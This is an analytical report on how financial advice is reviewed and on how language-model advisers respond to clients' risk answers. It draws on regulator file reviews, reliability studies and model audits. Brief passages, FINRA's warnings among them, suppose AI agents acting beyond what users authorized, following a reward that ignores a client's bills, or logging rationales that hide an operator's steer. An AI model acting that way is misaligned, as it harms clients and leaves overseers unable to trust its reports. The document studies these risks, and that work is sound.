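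ASIC asked the largest advice business at each institution for a list of new customers who had received advice in February 2015 on the institution's own superannuation platform, a type of pension account. It drew customers at random from these lists until it had 40 suitable files per institution, or 200 in total. ASIC staff and an outside company each reviewed half of the files using the same template, and their results were similar.

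In 75% of the files, the adviser had not shown that they met the best-interests duty and related obligations. In 19 files, or about 10%, ASIC had significant concerns about the effect on the customer's finances.

One published example is a single 58-year-old with no debts or dependants, who earned about A$63,000 a year and had A$150,000 in superannuation. The adviser recommended new income protection insurance, which raised the premium from A$132 a year to A$7,552. Raising the cover on the existing policy to the recommended level would have cost A$2,658. The adviser justified the new insurance by saying it would protect the customer's family from debt.

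ASIC also reviewed advice to set up self-managed superannuation funds, which are small private pension funds whose members act as trustees and choose the investments. In 2018 it examined 250 randomly selected files and found that 91% did not comply with the best-interests duty (Taylor, 2018, *SMSF advice fails ASIC scrutiny*).

ASIC returned to the subject in its *Review of SMSF establishment advice* (2025), this time reviewing 100 files from 27 advisers at 12 firms. The advisers had demonstrated compliance in 38 files but not in the other 62, and in 27 of those 62 ASIC had significant concerns that the advice would harm the client. ASIC used complaints, misconduct reports and other warning signs to pick the firms and advisers, and repeated in its *Financial advice update February 2026* (2026) that it had not intended the sample to be random or representative.

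Some advisers had acted as "order-takers". One adviser had three clients who each wanted a fund so that they could buy a particular investment. The adviser recommended the fund without properly investigating whether it suited them. ASIC was concerned that none of them needed to take such high risks to meet their objectives. An AI agent built to carry out instructions could easily fail in the same way.

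Seven of the 12 firms in the review had a fixed minimum starting balance for these funds, between A$200,000 and A$500,000, though four of them treated it only as a guide. In 21 of the 27 most worrying files, the fund was not cost-effective for the client. Starting balances in such cases ranged from A$163,000 to A$1.53 million, so even the highest fixed minimum would not have prevented all of this advice.

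### Why the failure rates differ

| Review | Files and selection | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FCA, pensions and investments (2017) | 1,142, random across the market | 4.3% unsuitable, 2.5% unclear |
| ASIC, in-house platforms (2018) | 200, random within one type of advice | 75% not shown to comply, including 10% of significant concern |
| ASIC, self-managed funds (2018) | 250, random within one type of advice | 91% did not comply |
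| ASIC, self-managed funds (2025) | 100, chosen by warning signs | 62% not shown to comply, including 27% of significant concern |

A random sample represents only the group it comes from. The FCA sampled all kinds of ordinary pension and investment advice, while ASIC's 2018 platform review sampled only cases in which advisers had recommended their employer's product. Findings also vary with the type of advice within Britain. When the FCA reviewed advice to give up pensions with a guaranteed income, it found 33% of that advice unsuitable, according to MoneyAge's *FCA ‘disappointed’ with findings from pension transfer advice review*.

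The definitions of failure differ even more. The FCA classed a file as "unsuitable" if the recommendation was wrong for the customer. ASIC failed a file if the adviser had not demonstrated compliance, even where the advice may have been harmless. ASIC said that among the 65% of platform files that failed without causing significant concern, some customers might have been slightly worse off, some would have seen no effect, and some files did not contain enough information to tell.

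The 75% and the 4.3% therefore measure different things. ASIC's 10% is a closer match for the FCA's 4.3%, and using it reduces the gap from a factor of 17 to about two. Even these figures are not equivalent, because ASIC reserved "significant concerns" for serious financial effects, while the FCA could call advice unsuitable without showing that the customer would lose much.

ASIC's targeted review in 2025 found a lower failure rate than its random review in 2018, which is surprising because sampling by warning signs usually raises the rate. Advice on self-managed funds may well have improved. But the 2025 sample covered only 27 advisers, and a few of them produced the most harmful files, so a different choice of advisers could have changed the result considerably.

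### Do file reviews reward paperwork?

Australia's Financial Services Council, which represents large financial firms, objected to the 2018 platform review. It argued that nobody should draw firm conclusions about advice without consulting the client and the adviser, according to MinterEllison's *ASIC reports on how large financial institutions manage conflicts of interest*. ASIC had relied on the files. When a file looked incomplete, it sometimes researched the customer's existing products, but it did not request further information to support the advice.

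Some coverage treated most of the failures as poor paperwork. In *ASIC report shows quality concerns still valid*, Wootton (2018) wrote that 130 of the 200 files fell short of ASIC's standard for record-keeping. Those files are the 65% that failed without causing significant concern, but ASIC's explanation doesn't support describing them all as record-keeping failures. Only one of its three categories consists of files with too little information, and ASIC did not publish how many files were in each. ASIC also noted that record-keeping had improved since its earlier work. Many advisers had recorded the customer's circumstances well and then recommended the in-house product without properly considering the one the customer already had.

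The FCA's 2017 review is a better test because it scored disclosure separately from suitability. Disclosure was acceptable in 52.9% of cases and unacceptable in 41.7%. Only 6.9% of the advice was not rated suitable, so the reviewers must have rated the advice suitable but the disclosure unacceptable in at least 34.8% of cases.

The quality of disclosure varied more between types of firm than the suitability of advice did. "Restricted" firms, which recommend from a limited range of products or providers, had acceptable disclosure in 75.0% of cases, against 39.5% for independent firms. Their advice was suitable in 97.0% of cases, against 90.8% for independent firms.

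However, most of the unacceptable disclosure concerned fees. For example, firms quoted an hourly rate without estimating the hours, or gave a very wide range of charges. The suitability reports, where advisers explain their reasons, were acceptable in 92.8% of cases. So the review contained few examples of good advice with badly recorded reasons, the kind of case the Australian industry was worried about.

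The council was probably right that reviewers should hear from the adviser. The FCA sent its detailed findings to each firm and invited corrections of fact. It received comments from 119 firms and changed its findings for 35 of them. Firms with a strong case were more likely to reply, so that proportion would not hold for all firms, but ASIC would probably have changed some of its results too if it had heard from advisers.

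A tidy file can also conceal bad advice. The FSA once tested wealth managers by comparing clients' portfolios with the firms' records of those clients. A portfolio can pass that test because the records are wrong, as they were when Korean bank staff altered customers' questionnaires.

Advice can also fail after the firm's own reviewers have checked it. In ASIC's 2025 review, 47 of the 100 files had a record of someone at the firm checking the advice before the client received it. ASIC failed 33 of these (70%), compared with 29 of the other 53 (55%). Firms often checked new advisers and advice that involved borrowing, which may have been riskier to begin with, so the checks probably didn't make the advice worse. But many checks missed serious problems, since 13 of the 27 files that worried ASIC most had been checked.

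On balance, file reviews can distinguish bad advice from bad paperwork if reviewers score the two separately, but a single figure for "non-compliance" hides the difference. Detailed records can also count against the adviser. ASIC could criticize the advice to the 58-year-old because the file contained the premiums, the adviser's reason and the facts that contradicted that reason.

A well-written rationale is weaker evidence of careful advice when a language model wrote it. A human adviser who writes three thoughtful pages about a client has at least spent time on the case, but a model can produce the same for any recommendation in seconds. Reviewers of AI advice will have to give more weight to the client's own words, the calculations and the trades.

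### The SEC's examinations of robo-advisers

SEC examiners visit firms to check their compliance, which covers much more than the advice in individual files. In November 2021, they reported on examinations of firms that provided automated advice or claimed to (SEC's *Observations from Examinations of Advisers that Provide Electronic Investment Advice* (2021)). They chose firms with different business models, client types and assets under management, according to BCLP's *The SEC Declares “You All Fail”* (2021).

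Seward & Kissel's *SEC Division of Examinations Staff Issues Risk Alert for Advisers* reports that nearly all of the firms received a deficiency letter, which lists problems the examiners want the firm to correct. A deficiency letter isn't a penalty, and SEC examinations of ordinary advisers often end with one too. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Finds Widespread Deficiencies Among Robo-Advisors* (2021) describes problems with advertising practices as well, so a firm could receive a letter even if all its clients had suitable portfolios.

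Two of the findings bear on suitability. Some firms relied on just a few data points about each client, which made the examiners doubt that the firms knew enough to give suitable advice. SEC staff had raised this concern in their 2017 guidance, which mentioned robo-advisers that built portfolios from a client's age, income and financial goals, information that would not include the 62-year-old's bill.

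Many firms also had no policies for assessing whether their algorithms performed as intended, according to CSS's *SEC Staff Issues Risk Alert on Robo-Advisers*. A firm that asks clients too few questions could discover the problem by testing its portfolios against realistic client profiles, but without such policies it may never run the test.

Examiners can check a robo-adviser more thoroughly than a human one. They can invent 10,000 clients, including some with large bills due soon, and run them all through the program. Because the program is fixed, examiners may learn little more from a hundred real files than from ten. Real files also might not expose a missing question, as the invented clients would, because a firm that never asked about upcoming bills would probably have no record of them.

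### What FINRA has said about AI agents

FINRA first discussed the risks of AI agents in its 2026 oversight report, released on December 9, 2025 (Debevoise, *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report*, 2025). According to Mayer Brown (2025), FINRA warned that agents may act without human approval, exceed what the user intended or authorized, and reason through so many steps that the result is hard to trace. FINRA suggested that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions, where a human should review them, and how to restrict what agents can do.

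FINRA followed this on January 27, 2026 with *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a paper by Greg Ruppert, the executive who oversees its regulatory operations (Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026)). FINRA's staff had asked numerous firms how they were using AI agents and found that firms were moving from discussion to early practical use. The paper describes six types of agent, including agents that execute trades and agents that monitor trading for misconduct.

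Ruppert argues that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees, and may lack the transparency and predictability that supervisors take for granted. A new employee at a brokerage would probably hesitate before putting money a client needs for bills into shares, even without a written rule against it. An agent may not, so the firm has to write down more of what it would expect a person to know.

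Another risk on the list is a badly designed reward. If a developer trains an agent to maximize returns without penalizing it for missing a bill, the agent may well invest the $60,000.

The paper creates no new requirements, which leaves firms to decide what an agent's log should contain.

### What an agent's log can and cannot explain

Suppose the 62-year-old's agent puts 60% of the $340,000, or $204,000, into shares and keeps $60,000 in cash. A complete log would show the client's message about the bill, the balances the agent looked up, the order it placed and whether the client approved it. If a gate checked the order, the log would also show the rule, the cash that would remain and the result. An examiner could verify each entry against the brokerage's records.

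A reviewer can also use the log to find gaps in what the agent knew. If the agent never asked about a pension and no document it opened mentioned one, it chose 60% without knowing how much of the client's spending the pension would cover.

The log can't show why the agent chose 60% instead of 30%. It may contain a sentence such as "The client has twenty years of experience and above-average risk tolerance, so 60% is appropriate." But the model generated that sentence the same way as the rest of its output, and could have written it even if the choice depended on an instruction from its operator to favor share funds. Human advisers' notes have this weakness too, since people also rationalize.

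An examiner can also run the model again with one fact changed. This requires the exact version of the model, its instructions and settings, and the data it saw at the time. The examiner also needs to repeat each run, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If the developer has withdrawn that version, the examiner may be unable to run it. A firm that rents its model from another company would find it difficult to meet ASIC's seven-year standard for reconstructing changes.

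The log may also be split between companies. When a customer connects an outside agent to a brokerage account, the brokerage can record the agent's requests and orders, but the conversation stays with the AI company. An examiner who saw only the brokerage's records would find a series of share purchases but no mention of a bill.

A firm can make less of the decision depend on the model's unexplained judgment. The 42% limit calculated earlier came from dividing a stated loss by a stated fall in share prices. If a separate program calculated that limit and the gate enforced it, a reviewer could use the log to explain fully why the agent could not put 60% in shares, but not why it chose 38% instead of 30%.

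## How accurately a risk profile describes a client

An examiner can check most of the 62-year-old's profile against documents. A bank statement shows the $400,000, and an invoice may show the $60,000. But no document confirms the tick for "above-average risk". The client might have ticked a different box on another day because of their mood or something they had read.

One way to judge the risk question is to ask the same people twice and compare their answers. If a person's answer changes each time, it is a poor basis for advice. The correlation between the two sets of answers is called the question's retest reliability. A correlation of 0 means the first answers don't help predict the second, and 1 means they predict them perfectly.

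### How often people change their answer

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, analyzed two public data sets of this kind. One comes from the Survey of Consumer Finances, the Federal Reserve's survey of American households, which interviewed the same households in 2007 and 2009. Both times, interviewers asked people how much financial risk they were willing to take when they saved or invested, and offered four answers ranging from substantial risk to none. The researchers kept the 3,712 households in which the same person answered both times.

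After two years, 41% of these people chose a different answer, and 7.5% moved by two or more levels. The retest reliability, the correlation between the two sets of answers, was 0.47. It measures how well people kept their relative positions, not how many gave the same answer twice, so it would have been 1 if everyone had moved up exactly one level.

In the Basel–Berlin Risk Study, participants rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10, and 171 of them across the two cities did so again six months later. Their two ratings had a correlation of 0.57, and 36% changed their rating by two points or more. Among those retested in Berlin, one in six changed it by at least three points.

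Both correlations are within the usual range for a single question about risk, but they are low for a measurement used to decide how to invest someone's savings. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability of three uncertainty preference measures* gives 0.8 as a benchmark for good retest reliability, though the tests are usually only one or two weeks apart.

Replacing the question with a game of simulated bets would probably make the profile worse. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures from 579,114 respondents. People's descriptions of their own attitudes and habits were more stable over time than their behavior in tasks. Different measures of risk preference also agreed poorly with one another.

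High reliability would not prove that an answer is accurate. A client who believes that bond funds cannot lose money might tick the same box every year because of that mistake. Still, the answers contain some information. Among otherwise similar households in the US panel, a one-level difference in the answer was associated with a difference of 10.4 percentage points in the proportion of financial assets held in shares.

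### How much of the change is real

The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two American interviews. Someone who lost a job that year may really have become less willing to take risk, and an adviser should adjust to that change. The average answer barely moved, from 1.72 to 1.83 on a scale of 1 to 4, so the crisis did not push everyone in the same direction, but real changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

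The six-month retest had no crisis in the middle, so Bakshi and colleagues used it to estimate how much of the American change was noise. The variance of the change between two answers is proportional to one minus their correlation, and this difference is 0.53 for the US panel. If noise alone would have produced a correlation of 0.57, it contributes 0.43, or about 80% of the total. Self-reported risk measures in the Basel–Berlin study had an average retest correlation of 0.68, which would put the noise at 60%. By these estimates, between a fifth and two-fifths of the variance reflects real changes of attitude. The calculation assumes that the two groups answer about equally noisily, although they live in different countries and used different scales.

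The crisis may also not be the main reason the American figure is lower. With only four boxes, a person near a boundary can switch boxes after a small change of mind. When the researchers treated the boxes as coarse divisions of a continuous scale, the American reliability rose to 0.56, almost the same as in Basel and Berlin. The sample was also small. With 171 people, the standard formula gives a range of about 0.46 to 0.66 for the correlation from sampling error alone.

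The shorter gap is the better guide for an adviser judging an answer the client has just given. The two-year gap is more relevant to an old answer on file, because the client's attitude may also have changed since.

Younger people's answers were also less stable. Among panel households with at least $5,000 in financial assets, 53% of people under 40 changed their answer, compared with 34% of those aged 60 and over. Younger people's lives may have changed more, so the difference does not show that they answered carelessly.

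### How much weight one answer deserves

An adviser who knows that a client's answer is noisy can combine it with a prediction based on other facts about the client. Suppose people with the 62-year-old's age, education, income and wealth give an average answer of 1.8, where 1 means no risk, 2 average risk, 3 above-average risk and 4 substantial risk. The client ticked 3, so the best estimate of their attitude lies somewhere between 1.8 and 3.

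Classical test theory, the standard mathematics of noisy measurements, treats an answer as the person's true attitude plus random error. Set the total variance of people's answers to 1. With a reliability of 0.47, differences in attitude account for 0.47 of that variance and error for 0.53. In the US panel, the facts predicted 0.21 of the variance. Random error is unrelated to the facts, so all of this 0.21 belongs to attitude. That leaves 0.47 − 0.21 = 0.26 of attitude that the facts cannot predict, out of 1 − 0.21 = 0.79 of answer that they cannot predict. The proportion of the unexpected part of an answer that reflects attitude is therefore:

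weight = (reliability − share explained by facts) / (1 − share explained by facts) = 0.26 / 0.79 = 0.33

The client's answer of 3 is 1.2 levels above the prediction of 1.8. Adding a third of that gap, 0.4, to the prediction gives an estimate of 2.2, which is much closer to "average" than to the box the client ticked. If the adviser's method adds 20 percentage points to the share allocation for each level, using 2.2 instead of 3 lowers the recommended allocation by 16 points, or $54,400 of the client's $340,000. The $60,000 stays in cash either way.

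The weight is lower than the reliability because the facts already predict some of the attitude that the answer measures. If they predicted none of it, the weight would equal the reliability. If the answer had no error, the weight would be 1 and the facts would not matter.

The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The error is unrelated to the person's attitude and to the facts. This fails if, for example, less wealthy clients tend to misread the question in the same direction.
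- The steps between answers are equal, so that moving from "none" to "average" means as much as moving from "above-average" to "substantial". On the continuous scale, which does not need this assumption, the weight is 0.40.
- The retest correlation measures reliability. Real changes of attitude between the interviews would make the question look noisier than it is, while people who remembered and repeated a careless answer would make it look better.

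Most of the uncertainty about the weight comes from the last assumption. The table applies the formula to other plausible reliabilities, keeping the share explained by facts at 0.21.

| Reliability | Source of the figure | Weight of one answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.47 | US panel, two years apart | 0.33 |
| 0.57 | Basel–Berlin, six months apart | 0.46 |
| 0.68 | Average of self-reported measures, Basel–Berlin | 0.59 |
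| 0.80 | Above any single-question retest Bakshi and colleagues know of | 0.75 |

For a recent answer, a weight near one-half is probably more realistic than one-third. But a developer who takes the answer at face value gives it a weight of 1, which none of these figures supports.

### Asking more questions

An adviser can also make the measurement better. If a client answers three questions about the same attitude and the adviser averages the answers, the attitude stays in the average while the errors partly cancel. The variance due to attitude remains 0.47, but the variance due to error falls from 0.53 to a third of that, about 0.18. Reliability is then 0.47 / (0.47 + 0.18), or 0.73 before rounding. Psychologists know the general version as the Spearman–Brown formula, where k is the number of questions and r the reliability of each:

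reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Five questions would be enough to pass the 0.8 benchmark. With three, the weight on the averaged answer would rise from 0.33 to about 0.60. It would not rise further because averaging reduces noise, so the facts also predict more of the average (0.32).

These gains require parallel questions, which measure the same attitude equally well and have unrelated errors. Three rewordings on one screen would not qualify, because a client can remember the first answer and repeat it. Questions about bonds, growth funds and past experience would not qualify either, because each measures something slightly different. The poor agreement between existing risk measures suggests that good parallel questions are hard to write, so 0.73 is a best case. For returning clients, an adviser could average answers from previous years, although old answers may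 be out of date.

Existing robo-adviser questionnaires seem to do badly on a related test, Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently answers to a questionnaire's questions correlate and needs only one sitting. CFA Institute (2019) summarizes a study by Tertilt and Scholz, who found that most of the questionnaires they examined fell short of the required level. A low score can mean noisy answers, but it can also mean that the questions cover different things. Income and attitude to loss, for example, both belong in a profile, but there is no reason why they should correlate.

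### What human advisers do with a profile

Better measurement helps only if the adviser uses the result, and the best evidence on human advisers suggests that many don't follow it closely. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2017) studied the portfolios of advised households in Canada. The data covered 5,920 advisers and 581,044 clients between 1999 and 2012, according to Alpha Architect (2017), and included each client's risk tolerance, age, investment horizon, income, occupation and financial knowledge. The adviser's identity explained considerably more of the differences in portfolio risk than all of these client characteristics together.

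In the 2014 working paper, which used a larger sample, Foerster and colleagues found that advisers did respond to the profile on average. The least risk-tolerant clients held about 40% of their portfolios in shares, and the most risk-tolerant about 80%. But individual clients varied so widely around these averages that their characteristics together explained only 13% of the variation. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 32%. An adviser at the 75th percentile gave clients about 20 percentage points more in shares than one at the 25th percentile.

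This pattern might arise because bold clients choose bold advisers, in which case the adviser's identity would stand in for client traits missing from the data. The researchers tested this with clients who had switched advisers. Because the same person appeared under two advisers, they could account for everything about a client that stays constant, including unrecorded traits. These constant characteristics explained 30% of the variation, and adding the adviser's identity still raised the figure to 45%.

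Random errors in clients' answers are not a good explanation either. If an adviser sensibly gave less weight to each client's stated risk tolerance because of such errors, portfolios would follow it less closely, which could partly explain why the figure is only 13%. But the errors average out over an adviser's many clients, so they should not leave one adviser's clients with far more in shares than another's.

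The adviser's own portfolio was the best predictor of clients' portfolios, though the researchers could see it for only some of the advisers, a little more than half. In *Costly Financial Advice*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2015) found that most advisers invested their own money much as they invested their clients'. They traded often, chased past returns and preferred expensive, actively managed funds. Many therefore probably believed in the advice they gave, even though some trades served only the adviser's interests. Sincere advice can be as unsuitable as self-interested advice for a client whose needs differ from the adviser's.

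In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) trained people to pose as clients with different portfolios and sent them to meet advisers. Some portfolios reflected a mistake that suited the adviser's financial interests, such as chasing funds with high recent returns. Others, such as a well-diversified portfolio of index funds with very low fees, went against those interests. Schoar says she became interested in the subject because many advisers earn their income from the fees their customers generate.

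The advisers generally failed to correct the clients' mistakes and often reinforced the ones that made the advisers money. They encouraged clients to chase returns and recommended actively managed funds with higher fees, even to clients who arrived with a low-fee, diversified portfolio. Because the researchers chose what each client brought to the meeting, a low-fee portfolio could not be a sign of a hidden need for expensive funds, as it could be in account records.

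ideas42's *Redefining Suitable Financial Advice* (2018), a brief by a behavioral research organization that worked on the study, connects these results with the vagueness of the word "suitable". That is plausible, since an expensive fund can match a profile as well as a cheap one. More accurate risk questions would not have changed the advice to the client with index funds.

### The same client at different robo-advisers

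Each robo-adviser applies its own method consistently, but the methods differ so much that a client's choice of firm can matter more than their answers. In 2023, the investment research company Morningstar created a hypothetical 30-year-old client with moderate risk tolerance who was saving for a house deposit in seven years. ThinkAdvisor's *Robo Portfolios Vary Widely for Same Client Profile* (2023) reports that Merrill recommended putting 91% in shares and E-Trade recommended 44%.

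Morningstar also invented a 40-year-old, again with moderate risk tolerance, who was saving for retirement in 25 years. Four of the seven services gave this client exactly the same portfolio as the house buyer. Amy Arnott of Morningstar suspected that these services gave more weight to risk tolerance than to time horizon. Two invented clients are too few to show how often this happens. Morningstar also could test only seven of the 20 services, because the others required people to register before trying the questionnaire.

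In *Trust me, I am a Robo-advisor*, Scherer and Lehner (2022) ran a much larger test. They wrote programs to fill in the questionnaires of 16 German robo-advisers with different combinations of answers, and collected about 243,000 recommendations. The questionnaires covered similar topics, with 15 asking about time horizon, 14 about acceptable fluctuations in value and 13 about monthly income.

The available portfolios were much less alike. Twelve of the 16 firms offered ten or fewer. The safest portfolio had no risky assets at one firm and 30% at another, while the riskiest ranged from 63% to 100%. Two firms could therefore agree completely on a client's risk profile and still be unable to recommend the same mix of assets.

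When a firm offers few portfolios, small differences between clients' answers can also lead to large differences between their portfolios. Solidvest, for example, offered only three, with 25%, between 40% and 50%, and 75% in risky assets. If a changed answer moved a client across a boundary, the share in risky assets would change by at least 15 percentage points, while other clients could change an answer and stay in the same portfolio.

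Scherer and Lehner then measured how much each answer affected the portfolio. Questions about risk were the most important at 12 firms, questions about experience at three and the investment goal at one. At three firms, including Solidvest, the risk questions alone determined the portfolio. If those answers are as unstable as the ones in the two retests, all of that noise carries through to the client's portfolio at these firms. Income and wealth had little effect at any firm, although every firm asked how much the client wanted to invest.

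American firms differ in similar ways. Morningstar's *Robo-Advisor Report* (2025) found no consensus on what to ask clients. It criticized E-Trade's and Merrill's questionnaires for leaving out risk capacity, while Wealthfront tried to measure both capacity and tolerance.

### Correcting an answer or overriding the client

Moving the 62-year-old's answer from 3 to 2.2 might give them a better-suited portfolio, but it might also override a choice that was theirs to make.

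The argument for correcting clients' answers is that clients don't choose their measurement error. Under the assumptions above, taking an answer at face value gives an average squared error of 0.53 in the US panel. Predicting the attitude from the facts alone gives an error of 0.26, and combining that prediction with the answer, using the right weight, gives 0.17. An adviser who corrected every answer would therefore be closer to most clients' attitudes than one who believed every answer. Two clients with the same attitude would also get more similar advice.

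The facts alone are more accurate than the client's own statement, which counts against this argument. However, if the reliability is above about 0.6, which the six-month retest does not rule out, the client's statement taken at face value is more accurate than the facts alone. Combining the two is the most accurate in both cases.

The main objection is that it is for the client to say how much risk they are willing to take, while age, income and wealth bear on how much they can afford to lose. Suppose a client whose facts match the 62-year-old's ticks "none". The formula moves this client from 1 to about 1.5, which would add roughly 11 percentage points of shares to the portfolio of someone who had refused all risk. This corrects the answer if the client ticked the wrong box, but if they meant it, the adviser has overruled them because of how similar people answer. Bakshi and colleagues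 point out that an adviser cannot tell from one answer which has happened.

The two sides also disagree about what a "true attitude" is. In test theory, it is roughly the average of the answers a person would give if asked many times. Someone who has thought hard and changed their mind would say their latest answer is their true attitude and the old average describes what they used to think.

Portfolio theory can justify overriding clients even more strongly. Scherer and Lehner describe a young government employee who dislikes risk but whose future salary, as safe as a government bond, makes up 90% of their total wealth. Putting all the employee's savings into shares exposes only 10% of that wealth, so it may be the right choice under the theory. The researchers doubt that the client would understand this advice, or that the argument would persuade a court after a large loss. They think robo-advisers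 avoid such advice because giving it would lose them customers' trust and regulators' approval.

When a client's answer conflicts with the facts or with an earlier answer, Bakshi and colleagues think the adviser should ask a follow-up question instead of silently changing the answer. ESMA expects the same of European firms. If a firm does discount answers, the researchers want it to do so in a separate step that others can check and that the firm can explain to the client.

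That seems the better approach, and the formula is still useful for deciding which clients to ask. An AI adviser could compare each answer with the prediction from the facts and follow up when they differ by, say, a full level. The 62-year-old's answer is 1.2 levels above the prediction, so the adviser would follow up. If the client confirms they can tolerate large swings in their retirement savings, the answer should count in full when the adviser chooses a portfolio for the $340,000, but it should not raise the client's limit on losses.

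A follow-up question can also pressure clients, as it did when Korean bank staff prompted them to ask for a product. An adviser that asked "Are you sure?" only after cautious answers would gradually move its clients into riskier portfolios, even if it accepted every reply. The firm should therefore use the same threshold for questioning cautious and risky answers, word the questions equally neutrally, and count how often clients revise their answers toward more risk and toward less.

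## Experiments on how language models use a client's profile

In an input-sensitivity audit, researchers describe a client to a language model and record its advice, then change one fact and ask again in a new conversation, so that the first answer cannot affect the second. This is hard to do with human advisers. The audit shows whether the model ignores facts that should change the advice or gives too much weight to facts that should matter little.

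In most of these experiments, clients' stated risk tolerance strongly influenced the models' advice. The findings differ more on how well the models used the rest of the profile.

### Which facts drive the recommendation

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, invented 1,000 clients and asked four GPT models to build each client a portfolio from 20 products, including savings accounts, bond funds, share funds and cryptocurrency. They varied the clients' ages, incomes, savings and debts almost independently. Among real people these tend to be correlated, which makes it hard to tell which one an adviser responded to.

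The researchers then fitted a simpler model, called a surrogate, to predict the language model's recommendations from the client's facts alone. If the surrogate predicts well, researchers can examine it to see which facts its predictions depend on, which they can't easily do with the language model itself. The surrogate for GPT-4o's share allocations explained 88% of the variation between clients. By coincidence, stated risk tolerance also accounted for 88% of that surrogate's predictive weight.

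| Model | Weight of risk tolerance: shares | Bonds | Cash and savings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 74% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 58% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 39% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 52% | Below 30% |

Ross and Lo write that risk tolerance had 57% to 88% of the weight across most models. That range fits GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Nano, but the figures for the other two models are lower. When GPT-5.4 decided how much to put in cash, the client's liquid assets mattered more than risk tolerance. That is mildly encouraging for someone like the 62-year-old, whose cash allocation should depend on a bill that has to be paid rather than on which risk tolerance box was ticked.

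These weights can be misleading, because a fact with a small weight can still change the advice considerably. Suppose an adviser recommends 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% in shares, depending on the client's risk tolerance, and adds 15 percentage points for anyone under 50. If every combination of risk tolerance and age group is equally common, risk tolerance contributes 500 to the variance of the recommendations and age contributes 56. A random forest, one of the two kinds of surrogate in the study, divides the weight roughly in proportion to variance, so it would give risk tolerance about 90% and age about 10%. Yet two clients who differ only in age can get advice 15 points apart.

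The weights also depend on which clients the researchers invent. If all 1,000 had reported the same risk tolerance, it would have had no weight. Because the facts varied independently, the sample could also include unusual clients, such as 25-year-olds with millions in savings.

Ross and Lo call the pattern "heuristic collapse", in which the model reduces a decision with many relevant factors to one or two. They note that Fieberg and colleagues, who tested 32 models in 2025, found a similar reliance on risk tolerance and considered it broadly appropriate under portfolio theory. Ross and Lo reply that stated risk tolerance measures only willingness, while suitability also requires capacity. This is legally correct, but as the example with age shows, a large weight on willingness doesn't prove that a model ignores capacity. The stronger evidence is that income had very little influence.

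### Web search and better-sounding explanations

Ross and Lo also ran the test with web search, since a deployed adviser would probably have it. The model they checked almost never searched when search was optional, so they required it.

With search, all four models spread clients' money across more products, though GPT-5.4 did so only slightly. The three GPT-5.4 models also gave different clients more similar portfolios. The average similarity between GPT-5.4's portfolios rose from 0.36 to 0.43, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The researchers suspect that search results steered the models towards a common set of current products.

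With search, GPT-5.4's portfolios became less tailored to the client, but its explanations seemed to improve. Two other language models compared explanations written with and without search for 100 clients. They rated the ones written with search as better tailored to the client in 37% of comparisons and chose neither in 60%.

*One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a working paper from the Frankfurt research institute SAFE, describes a similar mismatch. The study gave leading models the same portfolio problem in 21 countries, each in the local language. The explanations referred to local circumstances, but the advice was nearly uniform across countries and depended mainly on which model the household asked. The models also failed to account for the household's assets and debts, even when the prompt stated them. A reviewer who read only the explanations would have missed both problems.

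### Changing only the risk answer

Bakshi and colleagues used the repeated survey answers described earlier to test how much a model's advice changes when the same person answers the risk question differently. They gave seven models two descriptions of each of 800 households from the Federal Reserve's panel, one with the risk answer from 2007 and one with the answer from 2009. The descriptions were otherwise identical, with the same age, education, income, net worth and financial assets. The researchers call this a same-person audit.

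The models came from five companies and included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tests took place in October 2026 and used much newer models than most other experiments on financial advice.

Switching between a household's two answers moved the recommended percentage in shares by an average of 10.5 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5, the steadiest model, and 16.3 points for Mistral Large 4, the least steady. These averages include the many households that gave the same answer twice. Among households whose answer changed, the advice moved by 24 to 35 points, depending on the model. Random variation explains little of this, because sending an identical prompt twice moved the advice by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

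For clients aged 60 and over, a one-level change in the answer changed the recommended share allocation by about 25 percentage points. If the 62-year-old had ticked "average" instead of "above-average", a typical model might have recommended holding about $85,000 less of the $340,000 in shares.

The researchers also described another 100 households to the models eleven times each, once for every answer on a scale from 0 to 10. The models recommended 48 to 72 percentage points more in shares at an answer of 10 than at 0. Two of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol, recommended no shares for any client who answered 0, however young or wealthy the client was. At an answer of 10, the models did take age into account, recommending an average of 85% in shares for clients under 40 and 55% for those aged 60 and over.

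Advice for households under 40 moved by 20.4 points on average, twice as much as for those aged 60 and over. This is because the models limit older clients' shares, which leaves more room for younger clients' advice to move, and because younger people changed their answers more often. Advice for poorer households also moved more, but age and other facts accounted for most of that difference.

Rewording the prompt had little effect on the result. The researchers tried three rewrites, including one that told the model it was a fiduciary and had to act in the client's best interest, and none changed any model's average movement by more than 2.5 points. A developer who adds such a sentence to the instructions to meet a best-interest duty should expect it to help little with this problem.

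The main limitation is that the prompt gave very few details about the client. It included no retirement date, upcoming bills or pension, and it asked for a single number. If it had mentioned the 62-year-old's $60,000, the model might have relied less on the ticked box. Advice should also change somewhat when a client's stated attitude changes, so part of the change in the model's answers is legitimate.

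### Whether the movement is too large

The previous section's formula gives a noisy answer less weight than a precise one. To test whether the models already do this, Bakshi and colleagues added a line to the prompt saying that answers to the question were very reliable. A model that had been discounting the answer should then have responded to it more strongly.

Five of the seven models barely changed when told the answer was very reliable, because their response to the plain answer was already at least 96% as strong. The figure was 89% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. It should have been about 33% according to the formula, given the reliability measured in the panel.

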